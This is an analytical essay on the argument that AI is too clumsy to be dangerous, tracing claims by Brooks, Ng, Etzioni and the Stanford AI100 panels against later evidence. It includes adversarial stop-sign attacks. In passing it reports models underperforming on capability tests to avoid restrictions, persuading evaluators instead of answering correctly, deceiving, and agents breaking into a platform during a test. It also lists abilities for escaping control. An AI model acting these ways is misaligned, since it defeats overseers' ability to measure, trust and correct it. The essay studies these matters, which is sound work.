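# The argument that AI is too incompetent to be dangerous, from 2014 to 2026

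## What the argument says and the forms it takes

People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous have often answered warnings by pointing to its mistakes. Robots fall over, chatbots miss questions a child could answer, and agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, botch simple errands. The doubters argue that machines this clumsy are no threat to anyone, let alone to the human species.

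The doubt is older than the mid-2010s. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes a panel convened in 2009 by the AAAI, a professional association of AI researchers, whose members were sceptical overall about runaway machine intelligence and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Doubters had a definite argument to answer from the summer of 2014, when Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*. In it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking would be very hard to control. He argued that almost any goal would give such a machine reason to keep itself running, gather resources and resist shutdown, and that most goals people know how to write into software have consequences they did not foresee. He was concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss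 of humanity's control over its future.

Famous people took up the warning. In August 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. In October he told a symposium at MIT that it could be humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", in an interview reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He was answering a question about his new communication software, which learned how he wrote and suggested the next word. Sceptics went on to point out roughly this gap between software that suggests words and AI that could end the human race.

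Much of the field was unconvinced. Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that people would stay in charge "for a decently long time". The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng gave similar answers. Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld, computer scientists at the University of Washington, called fears of a machine takeover greatly exaggerated, given the state of the research. *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015), a review in SIAM News by Ernest Davis of New York University, called Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* overwrought and often misleading, but agreed with him that computers were not going to develop goals of their own and exterminate people.

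### The premises

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems fail at X, where X is something most people do easily.
2. Doing great harm requires X, or something at least as hard as X.
3. So AI systems cannot do great harm, and there is no cause for concern.

The argument concludes both that AI cannot do great harm and that it is no cause for concern. The first claim follows if the premises are true. The second needs the further premise that either AI will remain incompetent or people will notice the change early enough to act.

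The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a system that fails at X on some occasion may still be able to do X. But the argument depends mostly on the claim that harm requires X, which usually gets the least defence. Whether the argument is good or bad depends on which failure is put in place of X. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists some tasks that leading systems still did badly, according to evidence published before December 2025, including counting the objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. It is hard to believe that writing malicious software requires counting objects, but fairly plausible that a machine would need to recover from errors to outmanoeuvre its owners for months.

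### Five forms

People who argue this way do not all mean the same thing, and evidence that sinks one version can leave another untouched.

The most modest version is that AI is not dangerous now. A system already in use would refute it by causing great harm or by showing in a convincing test that it could. At the start of 2026, this version was well supported with respect to the most extreme danger, that AI permanently escapes human control, because Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to do so. But they also documented AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks, so anyone who makes the claim has to name the danger they mean. The claim also covers only the systems of the day, so it can quickly become outdated.

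A bolder version is that danger is a long way off. For example, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) found no evidence that "today's glitchy AI agents" could do AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to work out how to give very capable machines safe goals. If the missing ability appeared early, that would be evidence against this version, but people can only check for it if whoever makes the argument gives a date or at least names the ability, as the Brookings piece does.

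Whether there is "plenty of time" depends on how long safety work will take as well as how far off dangerous machines are. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) point out that working safety methods may take even longer to develop than the dangerous machines, in which case a distant danger is still a reason to start now. In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Littman had argued against starting so early, comparing the design of safeguards for a machine nobody understands yet to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety researchers have published a great deal, which is a weak reply because the publications might be useless. Their better reply is that AI systems already act in the world, so there is something to study.

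Some sceptics claim that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to misread its orders. They assume the machine is competent and argue that its competence rules out the disaster. On this view, a machine that turned the planet into paper clips because someone asked for paper clips would be too stupid to take over the planet. Yann LeCun, later Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related point about the engineers, who would have to be brilliant enough to build such a machine and careless enough to leave out the obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy answers that a system can be a powerful optimiser without sharing human goals. It can understand an order without having the aim of carrying it out.

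A system that can correctly state what its users want but does something else anyway would settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that provides part of this evidence. Feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that the systems' answers were right, without making the answers any better. Training had rewarded persuasion instead of correctness, but the result doesn't show whether the systems understood what the evaluators wanted.

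Domingos supplied the version that people quote most readily. In remarks that his university's computer science department shared in April 2015 (UW CSE, 2015), he said the trouble is not that machines are getting too smart and may take over, but that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world." He meant this as a serious warning about a different danger. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (2018), he wrote that AI was no more likely to turn on people than a hand is to slap its owner, but he also told readers that their first duty was to avoid complacency. He explained that AI systems lack common sense, so one might mistake a pedestrian for a windblown plastic bag. They also follow instructions too literally, so he advised thinking twice before telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs.

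He claims both that stupid machines are the problem and that smart ones are not, and the two claims need separate tests. Records showing that people catch nearly all the errors of deployed systems before anyone gets hurt would count against the first. Serious harm caused by a machine doing something difficult well would count against the second.

The most careful version of the argument relies on measured inability. A company tests a model on a specific dangerous task, finds that the model cannot do it, and offers the result as a reason to release the model (an "inability argument"). The task is a step towards the harm itself, so failing at it is much stronger evidence of safety than a robot falling over. The argument would be refuted if somebody else got the model to do the task with better instructions or tools. The tests may also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report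 experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Companies cannot always make the argument. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

These claims are scattered among the wider set of objections to existential risk from AI. Yampolskiy sorts those objections into six groups, placing the claim that the danger is far off under priorities and the claim about the too-clever machine under technical objections. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three objections that start elsewhere, including the objection that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does today. Yampolskiy also lists objections for later work,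 and two adjacent ones are an odd pair. The first is that AI cannot do some basic thing and so cannot endanger humanity, and the second is that the "real threat is AI being too dumb and making mistakes".

### What each danger requires

Those two related claims can both be right only if they concern different dangers. Three dangers need to be distinguished: accidents, misuse by people, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop or correct them. Swoboda and colleagues draw a similar distinction but group accidents with misuse, separating both from the danger of machines with goals of their own. They note that the two routes to harm assume different capabilities.

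An accident needs very little competence from the machine. It needs people to hand over a job and stop checking. As a rough model, the expected harm is

$$H = N \cdot e \cdot u \cdot c$$

where *N* is the number of times people use the system, *e* the share of uses that go wrong, *u* the share of errors that nobody catches, and *c* the average cost of an uncaught error. Better systems have a lower *e*. But people use a better system more and check it less, so *N* and *u* may climb. With invented numbers: 1,000 uses, a 10% error rate and one error in ten slipping through give 10 harmful errors. Cut the error rate to 1%, let use grow to 20,000 and let half the errors slip through, and there are 100. A system that always failed would hurt hardly anyone, because nobody would rely on it.

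There is decent but narrow evidence that people become lax about checking AI systems' work. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. The experiment used an annotation task, which is very different from surgery or motorway driving.

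Misuse needs competence at whichever step the person cannot manage alone. The person supplies the motive, the plan and the common sense. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues, who took an AI system built to design medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The system could not have held a conversation. (Designing a molecule is also a good way short of making and using one, and those steps stay hard.)

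Misuse is forgiving of failure as well. Suppose a tool succeeds at some step only 5% of the time, each try is cheap, and the user can tell when it has worked. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

Loss of control makes nearly the opposite demand. A machine working against its owners would have to get many things right in a row. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and any slip gives it away, its chance of getting through fifty steps is

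$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08.$$

So a 5% success rate can be enough for a criminal, while a 95% success rate at each step can be far too low for a rogue machine. The 8% figure for the machine assumes that a single error ends the attempt. A machine that notices and repairs its errors, or that nobody is watching closely, would succeed much more often.

Bengio and colleagues list abilities that an AI would probably use to escape human control, including long-range planning, deception, evading oversight, persuasion, and copying itself to new computers. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough. The system would also need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the chance. Bengio and colleagues set aside a slower, passive kind of loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop directing what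 happens. This kind requires far less capable AI, and it is close to what Domingos was complaining about.

An AI system's mistake is evidence against a particular danger only if that danger requires the ability the system turned out to lack. In an accident, the mistake itself may cause the harm.

### Capability, reliability and brittleness

It also matters whether a blunder reflects limited capability, low reliability or brittleness. Capability is what a system can do at its best, with good instructions and tools. A phone's dictation feature, for example, may transcribe a whole page without error in a quiet room, with a good microphone and a patient speaker. Reliability is how often the system does the task correctly under ordinary use, which for dictation might be nine messages in ten. Brittleness is failing badly on cases that differ slightly from the ones the system handles well, as when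 dictation produces nonsense because a kitchen tap is running.

Sceptics are mistaken when they treat one silly answer as the measure of what an AI system can do. Such an answer is some evidence of brittleness but almost none about capability. A polished demonstration proves capability, but enthusiasts are wrong to take it as proof of reliability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that success in one setting does not establish reliability in another, and that gaps in testing are a reason to test more, not evidence of a hidden ability.

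Both mistakes are easy to make about current systems because their abilities are so uneven. Bengio and colleagues call these abilities "jagged". In 2025, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. People's instincts about competence come from dealing with other people, and a person who could do the mathematics could also count the apples in a photograph.

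### Scoring a claim

The two sides disagree partly about the future and partly about what counts as evidence, and each accuses the other of making claims that no evidence could contradict. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that arguments for existential risk have no testable content, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who describes a specific way a system could escape.

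Sceptics should meet the standard they set for others. A fair score records three things: the claim as originally worded, with its date; the evidence that would count against it; and the outcome. The outcome is "held" if the time allowed has passed and the contrary evidence has not appeared, "failed" if it has appeared, and "undecided" if the time is not up or the wording is too loose to tell. The score should cover only the danger the speaker was discussing. For example, bad medical advice from a chatbot does not count against a 2015 claim that robots would not revolt.

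If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record that the claim that it could not do so was wrong. The useful entries therefore concern earlier steps, such as whether a machine can do something that someone said it could not.

Some early claims show how the rule works and how often it gives an unsatisfying answer. Carpenter's "decently long time" has no end date, so the claim stays undecided. Domingos predicted in 2018 that within a decade or so everyone would have a "digital double", an AI companion more indispensable than a smartphone, and that prediction can be judged around 2028. On the other side of the debate, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that within thirty years, or by 2023, people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". He did not say whether "means" requires a finished machine or only the chips and methods to build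 one, and whether he was wrong depends on which he meant.

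## Brooks, Ng and the Stanford panel, 2014 to 2016

Rodney Brooks answered the warnings of 2014 in November, between Musk's talk at MIT and the BBC's report of Hawking's interview. He had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory for ten years, and his former company, iRobot, made the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. "I say, relax. Chill," he wrote in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), on Robohub. He thought the people who were worried, who worked in technology but not in AI, had mistaken progress in one part of intelligence for progress towards a machine with a will of its own.

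### What the Roomba does not know

Brooks accepted that deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large collections of examples, had made real progress. A network could tell whether a picture showed a cat. But he said it had no grasp of "catness" and did not know that cats and dogs are more like each other than like salamanders. It could not explain how it knew a fact, work out what followed from that fact, or consider what would happen if the fact were false, and it had no desires.

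Brooks thought the Roomba perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot, since most others repeated a fixed routine or had a person steering them. A Roomba comes out on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, stops short of the stairs, and circles a patch of floor until its sensors no longer pick up the sound of dirt. But it treats a person as one more obstacle. Brooks wrote that a Roomba does not know that people or houses exist, whereas dogs and even sheep have expectations about people.

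He then set out what a successful malevolent AI would need:

- intent, meaning goals of its own;
- a direct understanding of the world;
- dexterous hands "and/or other tools" with which it could outmanipulate people;
- an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them.

Brooks thought each of the last three would require much harder innovations than landing a winged machine on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of powered flight. He wrote that the work would take, "most likely, centuries", and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that with spectacular luck there would be AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, by 2044, and that robots using it "probably won't really be aware of us in any serious way".

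Faster computers alone did not solve the branch landing, because engineers had to work out the mathematics of a stalling wing. Brooks's other example was Cyc, for which Doug Lenat's team had spent some twenty years writing down common-sense facts as logical sentences without producing a program that understood the world even in a simple way. In 2014 this was fair evidence that the known methods of giving programs common sense were slow, but it couldn't rule out a faster one. Language models have since learned from ordinary text much of what Lenat's team wrote down by hand.

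The essay is weakest on dates. Brooks cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's review of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts' predictions looked no different from other people's and tended to put it 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That is as good a reason to distrust a forecast of centuries as a forecast of twenty years.

He was also answering a slightly different worry from Bostrom's, since a machine with a badly chosen goal need not bear anyone ill will.

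Most of Brooks's "few hundred years" is still to come, so that claim is undecided. His forecast about AI with a lizard's intentionality may stay undecided even in 2044, since nobody has a test for such intentionality. If awareness means telling a person from a chair, which the Roomba can't do, his forecast about awareness was wrong, because self-driving taxis recognise pedestrians and predict where they will walk. If he meant the kind of awareness an animal has, nobody can say whether he was right.

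### Performance and competence

*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) put the underlying idea more carefully by distinguishing performance from competence. Performance is how well a machine does a particular task, and competence is the wider ability that a person who did the task equally well would have.

Brooks's main example was a network that labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who gave that label could presumably also point to the baby, notice if its feet were where its ears should be, and work out how to pick it up. The network could do none of this, and a collage of baby parts might have fooled it. He made the same point about chess programs. They outplay every human, but they can't explain why a move is good, except that it leaves the opponent with worse options, and they don't know that they are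 playing chess. He compared the fear of runaway AI to seeing a better internal combustion engine and concluding that warp drives would soon follow.

Brooks's point that machines can perform well without competence is a correct and still necessary warning about demonstrations, but it is much less useful as a reassurance. Showing that a machine lacks competence does not show that it will perform badly at something harmful. A chess program can beat a human player without knowing that it is outsmarting anyone, and a drug-design system with almost no competence in Brooks's sense generated thousands of potential chemical weapons.

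The distinction is a stronger argument against loss of control, the danger Brooks had in mind, because a system with one narrow skill would soon get stuck.

Brooks said that nobody knew how long the narrowness would last. Researchers were already trying to teach networks about the layout of images, but he thought the approach might reach a dead end. He also gave two examples of experts being too pessimistic. Many had been sure that backpropagation, the learning algorithm behind deep learning, had no future, and the image labels of 2014 were much better than practitioners would have predicted five years earlier. He nonetheless concluded that people were "grossly overestimating" what machines could do "today and in the next few decades". Within a few years, image systems could routinely outline each object in a picture, which closed one of the gaps he had described. His claim about the coming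 decades is still undecided, and the part of his example that has held up best is the robot's task of picking up the baby.

### Mars, falling robots and a talk in Zagreb

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who was then leading AI work at the Chinese search company Baidu, told a reporter for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". It might be a pressing problem in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

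Ng supported the joke with evidence from machine translation. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than anybody could read in a lifetime, but were still much worse than human translators who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". Language models still need far more text than people do, so he was right about the difference. But it was a poor guide to how good the systems could get, because companies kept supplying more data and computing power, and translation improved enormously. The networks of 2026 have new designs but still learn by backpropagation, so it is debatable whether their algorithms are significantly different from those of 2015.

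The Mars comparison makes the problem sound gradual. Overcrowding would build up visibly over decades, and the settlers could respond when it began to hurt. People might have no such time to respond to a machine they could no longer correct. Ng was also one of the people building AI. Others in the field were less relaxed, including Demis Hassabis, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company, DeepMind, to Google. Ng's forecast of "maybe hundreds of years", followed by "I don't know", is too vague to score. His claim that nobody could usefully work on the problem is separate from that forecast.

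In June 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California. Robots had to do tasks that a nuclear accident might require, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Many fell over, some while dealing with the door, and a widely shared video of the falls gave sceptics an illustration of their argument. The falls were good evidence that walking robots were unreliable in 2015, but hardly any evidence about software without a body. The winning robot, built by a South Korean team, completed all eight tasks within the hour allowed, partly because it could kneel and roll on wheels, which got round the problem of balance. Anyone who argues that a machine must master a particular skill before it can do harm therefore has to show that it couldn't do the harm another way.

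Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and essayist, criticized Bostrom's reasoning in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, which he published as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his site, Idle Words. He began with the physicists at Los Alamos, who asked before the first atomic test whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and could trust the result because they understood the relevant laws fairly well.

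Ceglowski listed six premises he thought Bostrom's argument needed: (1) thinking minds exist; (2) the brain is ordinary matter, so engineers could in principle copy what it does; (3) many other kinds of mind are possible, and human intelligence is not a natural limit; (4) computers can still get much smaller and faster; (5) an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and (6) whatever its goals, it would want to redesign itself to be more intelligent. Together they lead to what Ceglowski summed up as "RAAAAAAR!", a runaway machine.

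He was mocking the argument, but his list shows why AI's blunders do little to weaken it. None of the six premises is about what AI could do in 2016, and all of them are compatible with a robot that fell over in Pomona. The premises also give no dates, so they can't be scored as forecasts. Blunders are relevant to when a dangerous machine might arrive, but an opponent who wants to show that it never will has to attack a premise, and the last two are the most open to challenge. The Los Alamos story doesn't help the sceptics much either, since nobody working on AI could do a comparable calculation.

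### A poll of eighty fellows

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed AI researchers in March 2016. The AAAI, the professional association whose 2009 panel had been sceptical, sent his survey to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

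Eighty fellows (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. In September Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and had then treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unworried, though he was one of the best-known people worried about the risk. They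 wrote that the same numbers would have supported a headline saying 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

They could also cite a more relevant survey, in which Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about the consequences of human-level machine intelligence. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that it would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. But only 29 of the hundred answered, so this result is weak evidence too.

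Dafoe and Russell added a warning from the history of physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a leading expert can be wrong about future technology, but not how often that happens. Many technologies that experts dismissed never arrived.

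Etzioni replied in a conciliatory tone, apologising for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his view that claims about risk need data, and wrote that "time will tell". He had conceded more to Inverse, saying that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, which is not far from Russell's position. The same article cited programs' routine failure on an eighth-grade science test as evidence that such AI was a long way off. In 2019 a program from Etzioni's institute correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on New York's version of the exam, excluding those with diagrams.

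The fellows who ruled out the first decade were right, since no system had met Bostrom's definition by March 2026, ten years after the poll. The window that 7.5% of the fellows chose has now opened and runs to 2041. But the poll's question could not support Etzioni's reading of the answers, whatever happened later. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That survey was about policy rather than dates, so comparing it with Etzioni's cannot show how far opinion moved.

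### Three reports from Stanford

Brooks and Etzioni both sat on the panel that wrote the most authoritative reassurance of the period, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). It was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford project launched in December 2014 that asks a new panel of experts to assess the state of the field every five years or so.

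The Stanford panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. Etzioni is quoted in gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe* as saying that "the fearmongering is not based on any data".

The finding carries weight, but it is not independent support for Brooks and Etzioni, who helped write it. The organisers admitted other limits in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They had expected several years to shape the project but had to work much faster, and the panel's 17 members came from a narrower range of fields and places than they had wanted.

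In the same news article, Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat but rejected the conclusion "that there is no long-term risk", which he thought the panel had implied by dismissing people with long-term concerns. The physicist Max Tegmark thought the panel was too quick to dismiss the risk from unforeseen technological shifts.

The panel was right that the threat was not imminent, since AI has not destroyed or enslaved humanity in the ten years since. Its statement about long-term goals is harder to judge, because the panel did not say how long the near future was. The statement was correct if the panel meant five years. If it meant ten, the answer depends on whether an agent that works for hours or days towards a goal somebody gave it has a "self-sustaining" goal, which people will disagree about.

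The same panel expected automated trucks, flying vehicles and personal robots to be commonplace by 2030, though it thought technical obstacles would confine them to certain niches. With about four years left, that forecast looks optimistic, at least for the robots. Progress since then has mostly been in thinking machines, which the panel was calm about, rather than in the physical machines it had hopes for.

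The emphasis had changed by September 2021, when the second AI100 report came out. Its first listed author is Michael Littman, who had made the airbag comparison in 2015. In the chapter on dangers, *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), the panel wrote in one sentence that losing meaningful control of AI systems becomes more concerning as they grow more capable and as society comes to depend on them. In another, it mentioned research on making systems less reliant on explicit objectives, which are easy to get wrong. Nearly all the rest of the chapter was about harm that AI was already doing or making easier.

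Much of that harm came from systems that worked poorly. Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women. An audit of another hiring tool found that it favoured applicants who were named Jared or had played lacrosse at high school. Software that predicted which hospital patients would get worse could fail when doctors changed how they ordered tests, and staff sometimes ignored it and sometimes trusted it when it was wrong. The panel noted that such over-reliance had also been a central concern of the first panel in 2016.

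One case from 2021 belongs to both debates. Optum sold an algorithm that picked out patients for extra medical care. Its designers kept race out of the data but designed it to consider how much each patient would cost in future. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. It worked as specified, but its designers had specified the wrong thing. Russell has the same worry about superintelligence, except that people could find and correct Optum's mistake.

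The third panel reported in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main conclusions, including that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", that AI has become a transformative force in active wars, and that cybersecurity is a major area of risk. The panel also concluded that AI was transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, fields people had believed were beyond its reach. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired the 12 members, who warned that their report would be out of date by the time anyone read it (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

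By the third report, the panels no longer expressed confidence that these risks existed only in films. Some of the change in tone must come from the change in membership rather than from experts changing their minds, since only one person, the roboticist Julie Shah, served on both the 2016 and 2021 panels. "Emerging" is also much weaker than "imminent", and the 2026 panel did not say that its predecessor had been wrong about the near term.

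### Brooks's list in 2026

Brooks tied his reassurance to particular missing abilities, which makes it possible to check them one at a time.

Brooks was right in 2014 that deep learning did not give machines goals. Developers have since built agents that take a goal from a user and work towards it over many steps, including the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Whether these agents have intent in a deeper sense is a philosophical question. But Brooks credited a robot vacuum cleaner with more volition than any other robot because it kept a schedule and looked for dirt, and by that standard the agents of 2026 have far more volition than the vacuum cleaner did.

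Most of Brooks's complaints about understanding no longer hold as he worded them. A chatbot can explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and it can reason about what would follow if some fact were false. It can also describe how it reached an answer, though the description may not match what happened inside the network. But Brooks asked for "direct" understanding and raised the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols in a computer come to refer to things in the world. A system that learned about cats mainly from text and pictures may still lack what he meant. In 2025, leading systems still lacked even the basic ability to count apples in a photograph.

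There is early evidence that AI can outwit people. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said at the launch of its 2026 edition that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The interviewer in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) listed early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Fooling an evaluator in an experiment is much easier than outmanoeuvring a wary organisation for a year, so AI has at most partly met this item on Brooks's list.

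Brooks has been unusually willing to check his own forecasts. He published a set of dated technology predictions on 1 January 2018 and has marked them every January since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on what had surprised him and what he had missed eight years before. Later that year he retired the long tables of old predictions, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) he wrote that many things had not gone in the directions everyone had expected. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* makes predictions that run to the start of 2036, including on humanoid robots. He still has a case on robot hands. In a separate essay, he argued that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous despite at least hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. The third AI100 panel seems to agree that the problem is unsolved.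 Robohub reported in November 2026 that the panel had listed embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, among the field's open grand challenges.

Robots' clumsiness protects people from some dangers of AI more than others. Brooks's own wording was hands "and/or other tools", and a program with network access can copy files, send messages and spend money without hands. According to Constantin, the third AI100 panel reported that AI systems had already found serious security flaws in code. Dexterity matters more for the most extreme outcome. Power stations and chip factories need people to run and repair them, so a machine that got rid of humanity in 2026 would soon stop working. That is an obstacle for a machine that plans ahead, but it would not prevent a machine from making a catastrophic mistake or a person from using AI to kill.

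### From "not imminent" to "do not work on it"

According to GeekWire's account of the first two reports, the 2016 panel warned that fear and suspicion of AI would get in the way of making the technology safe and reliable. The panel did not tell anyone to stop working on safety. Brooks and Ng gave stronger advice. Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time", and Ng called work on the problem unproductive.

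That advice does not follow from the predicted dates, because Brooks, Ng and Etzioni offered evidence about how far off the danger was but not about how long the safeguards would take to develop. Dafoe and Russell compared the advice to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

Etzioni's poll cannot show whether waiting was safe, because the answer "more than 25 years" would have covered both a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 and one who expected it in the year 3000. If safeguards take 30 years, work that began in 2016 would be finished by 2046, in time for superintelligence in 2050, but work that began in 2026 would not be finished until 2056. The ten-year delay would make no difference if superintelligence arrived in 3000.

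Ng's claim about productivity is the better argument, because early work is wasted if nobody knows what to build. A good deal of the safety research of the time imagined machines that pursued one explicit goal, and some of it did not carry over to the language models that arrived instead. But Russell opened a centre for work on the problem in the same week that the first Stanford report came out, and five years later the second AI100 panel cited the centre's progress. A clearer counterexample came in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were worried about misspecified goals taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two video clips looked more like one. The method has faults, including a tendency to reward persuasive answers over correct ones, but it was already available when companies needed a way to make chatbots follow instructions, and they used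 it.

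## Self-driving and driver-assistance crashes

Drivers were already letting software steer their cars while Brooks, Ng and the Stanford panel were discussing machines of the distant future. By the time Domingos published his plastic-bag example in 2018, a car had killed a pedestrian whom its software failed to identify.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Researchers knew that image software was brittle, and knew how to make it fail on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the simplest case the attacker looks for a small change δ to an image *x* such that

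$$f(x+\delta)=t, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where *f* is the classifier, *t* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and ε is a limit that keeps the change too small for people to notice or care about.

Fooling a classifier is harder with a real object than with a digital image, because a camera sees the object from changing distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), a team that included Ivan Evtimov and Kevin Eykholt put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it a speed limit sign. The classifier did so in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

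Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that the stickers did not work on the standard detectors of the time. A classifier labels a picture of a sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene, which is closer to what a car does. But in 2018, some of the researchers who had made the original stickers produced posters and stickers that hid stop signs from a popular detector in most of the frames they filmed. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) described an attack that put an inconspicuous dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign.

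Altered stop signs posed only a modest threat to motorists, since a vandal who wants to cause a crash can simply steal the sign. The experiments matter more as evidence about what the networks had learned, because a person who can read stop signs would not mistake one with a few stickers on it for a speed limit sign. But investigators learned the most about partly automated cars from two crashes that involved no attacker.

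### Williston, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on a Florida highway at 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car within its lane and controlled its speed to keep a distance from the car ahead. A truck coming the other way turned left across the highway. The Tesla struck the side of the trailer and went underneath it, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver.

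The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed a Tesla crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Neither the Tesla nor its driver braked, though the two vehicles' drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The Tesla driver had last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, to raise the cruising speed.

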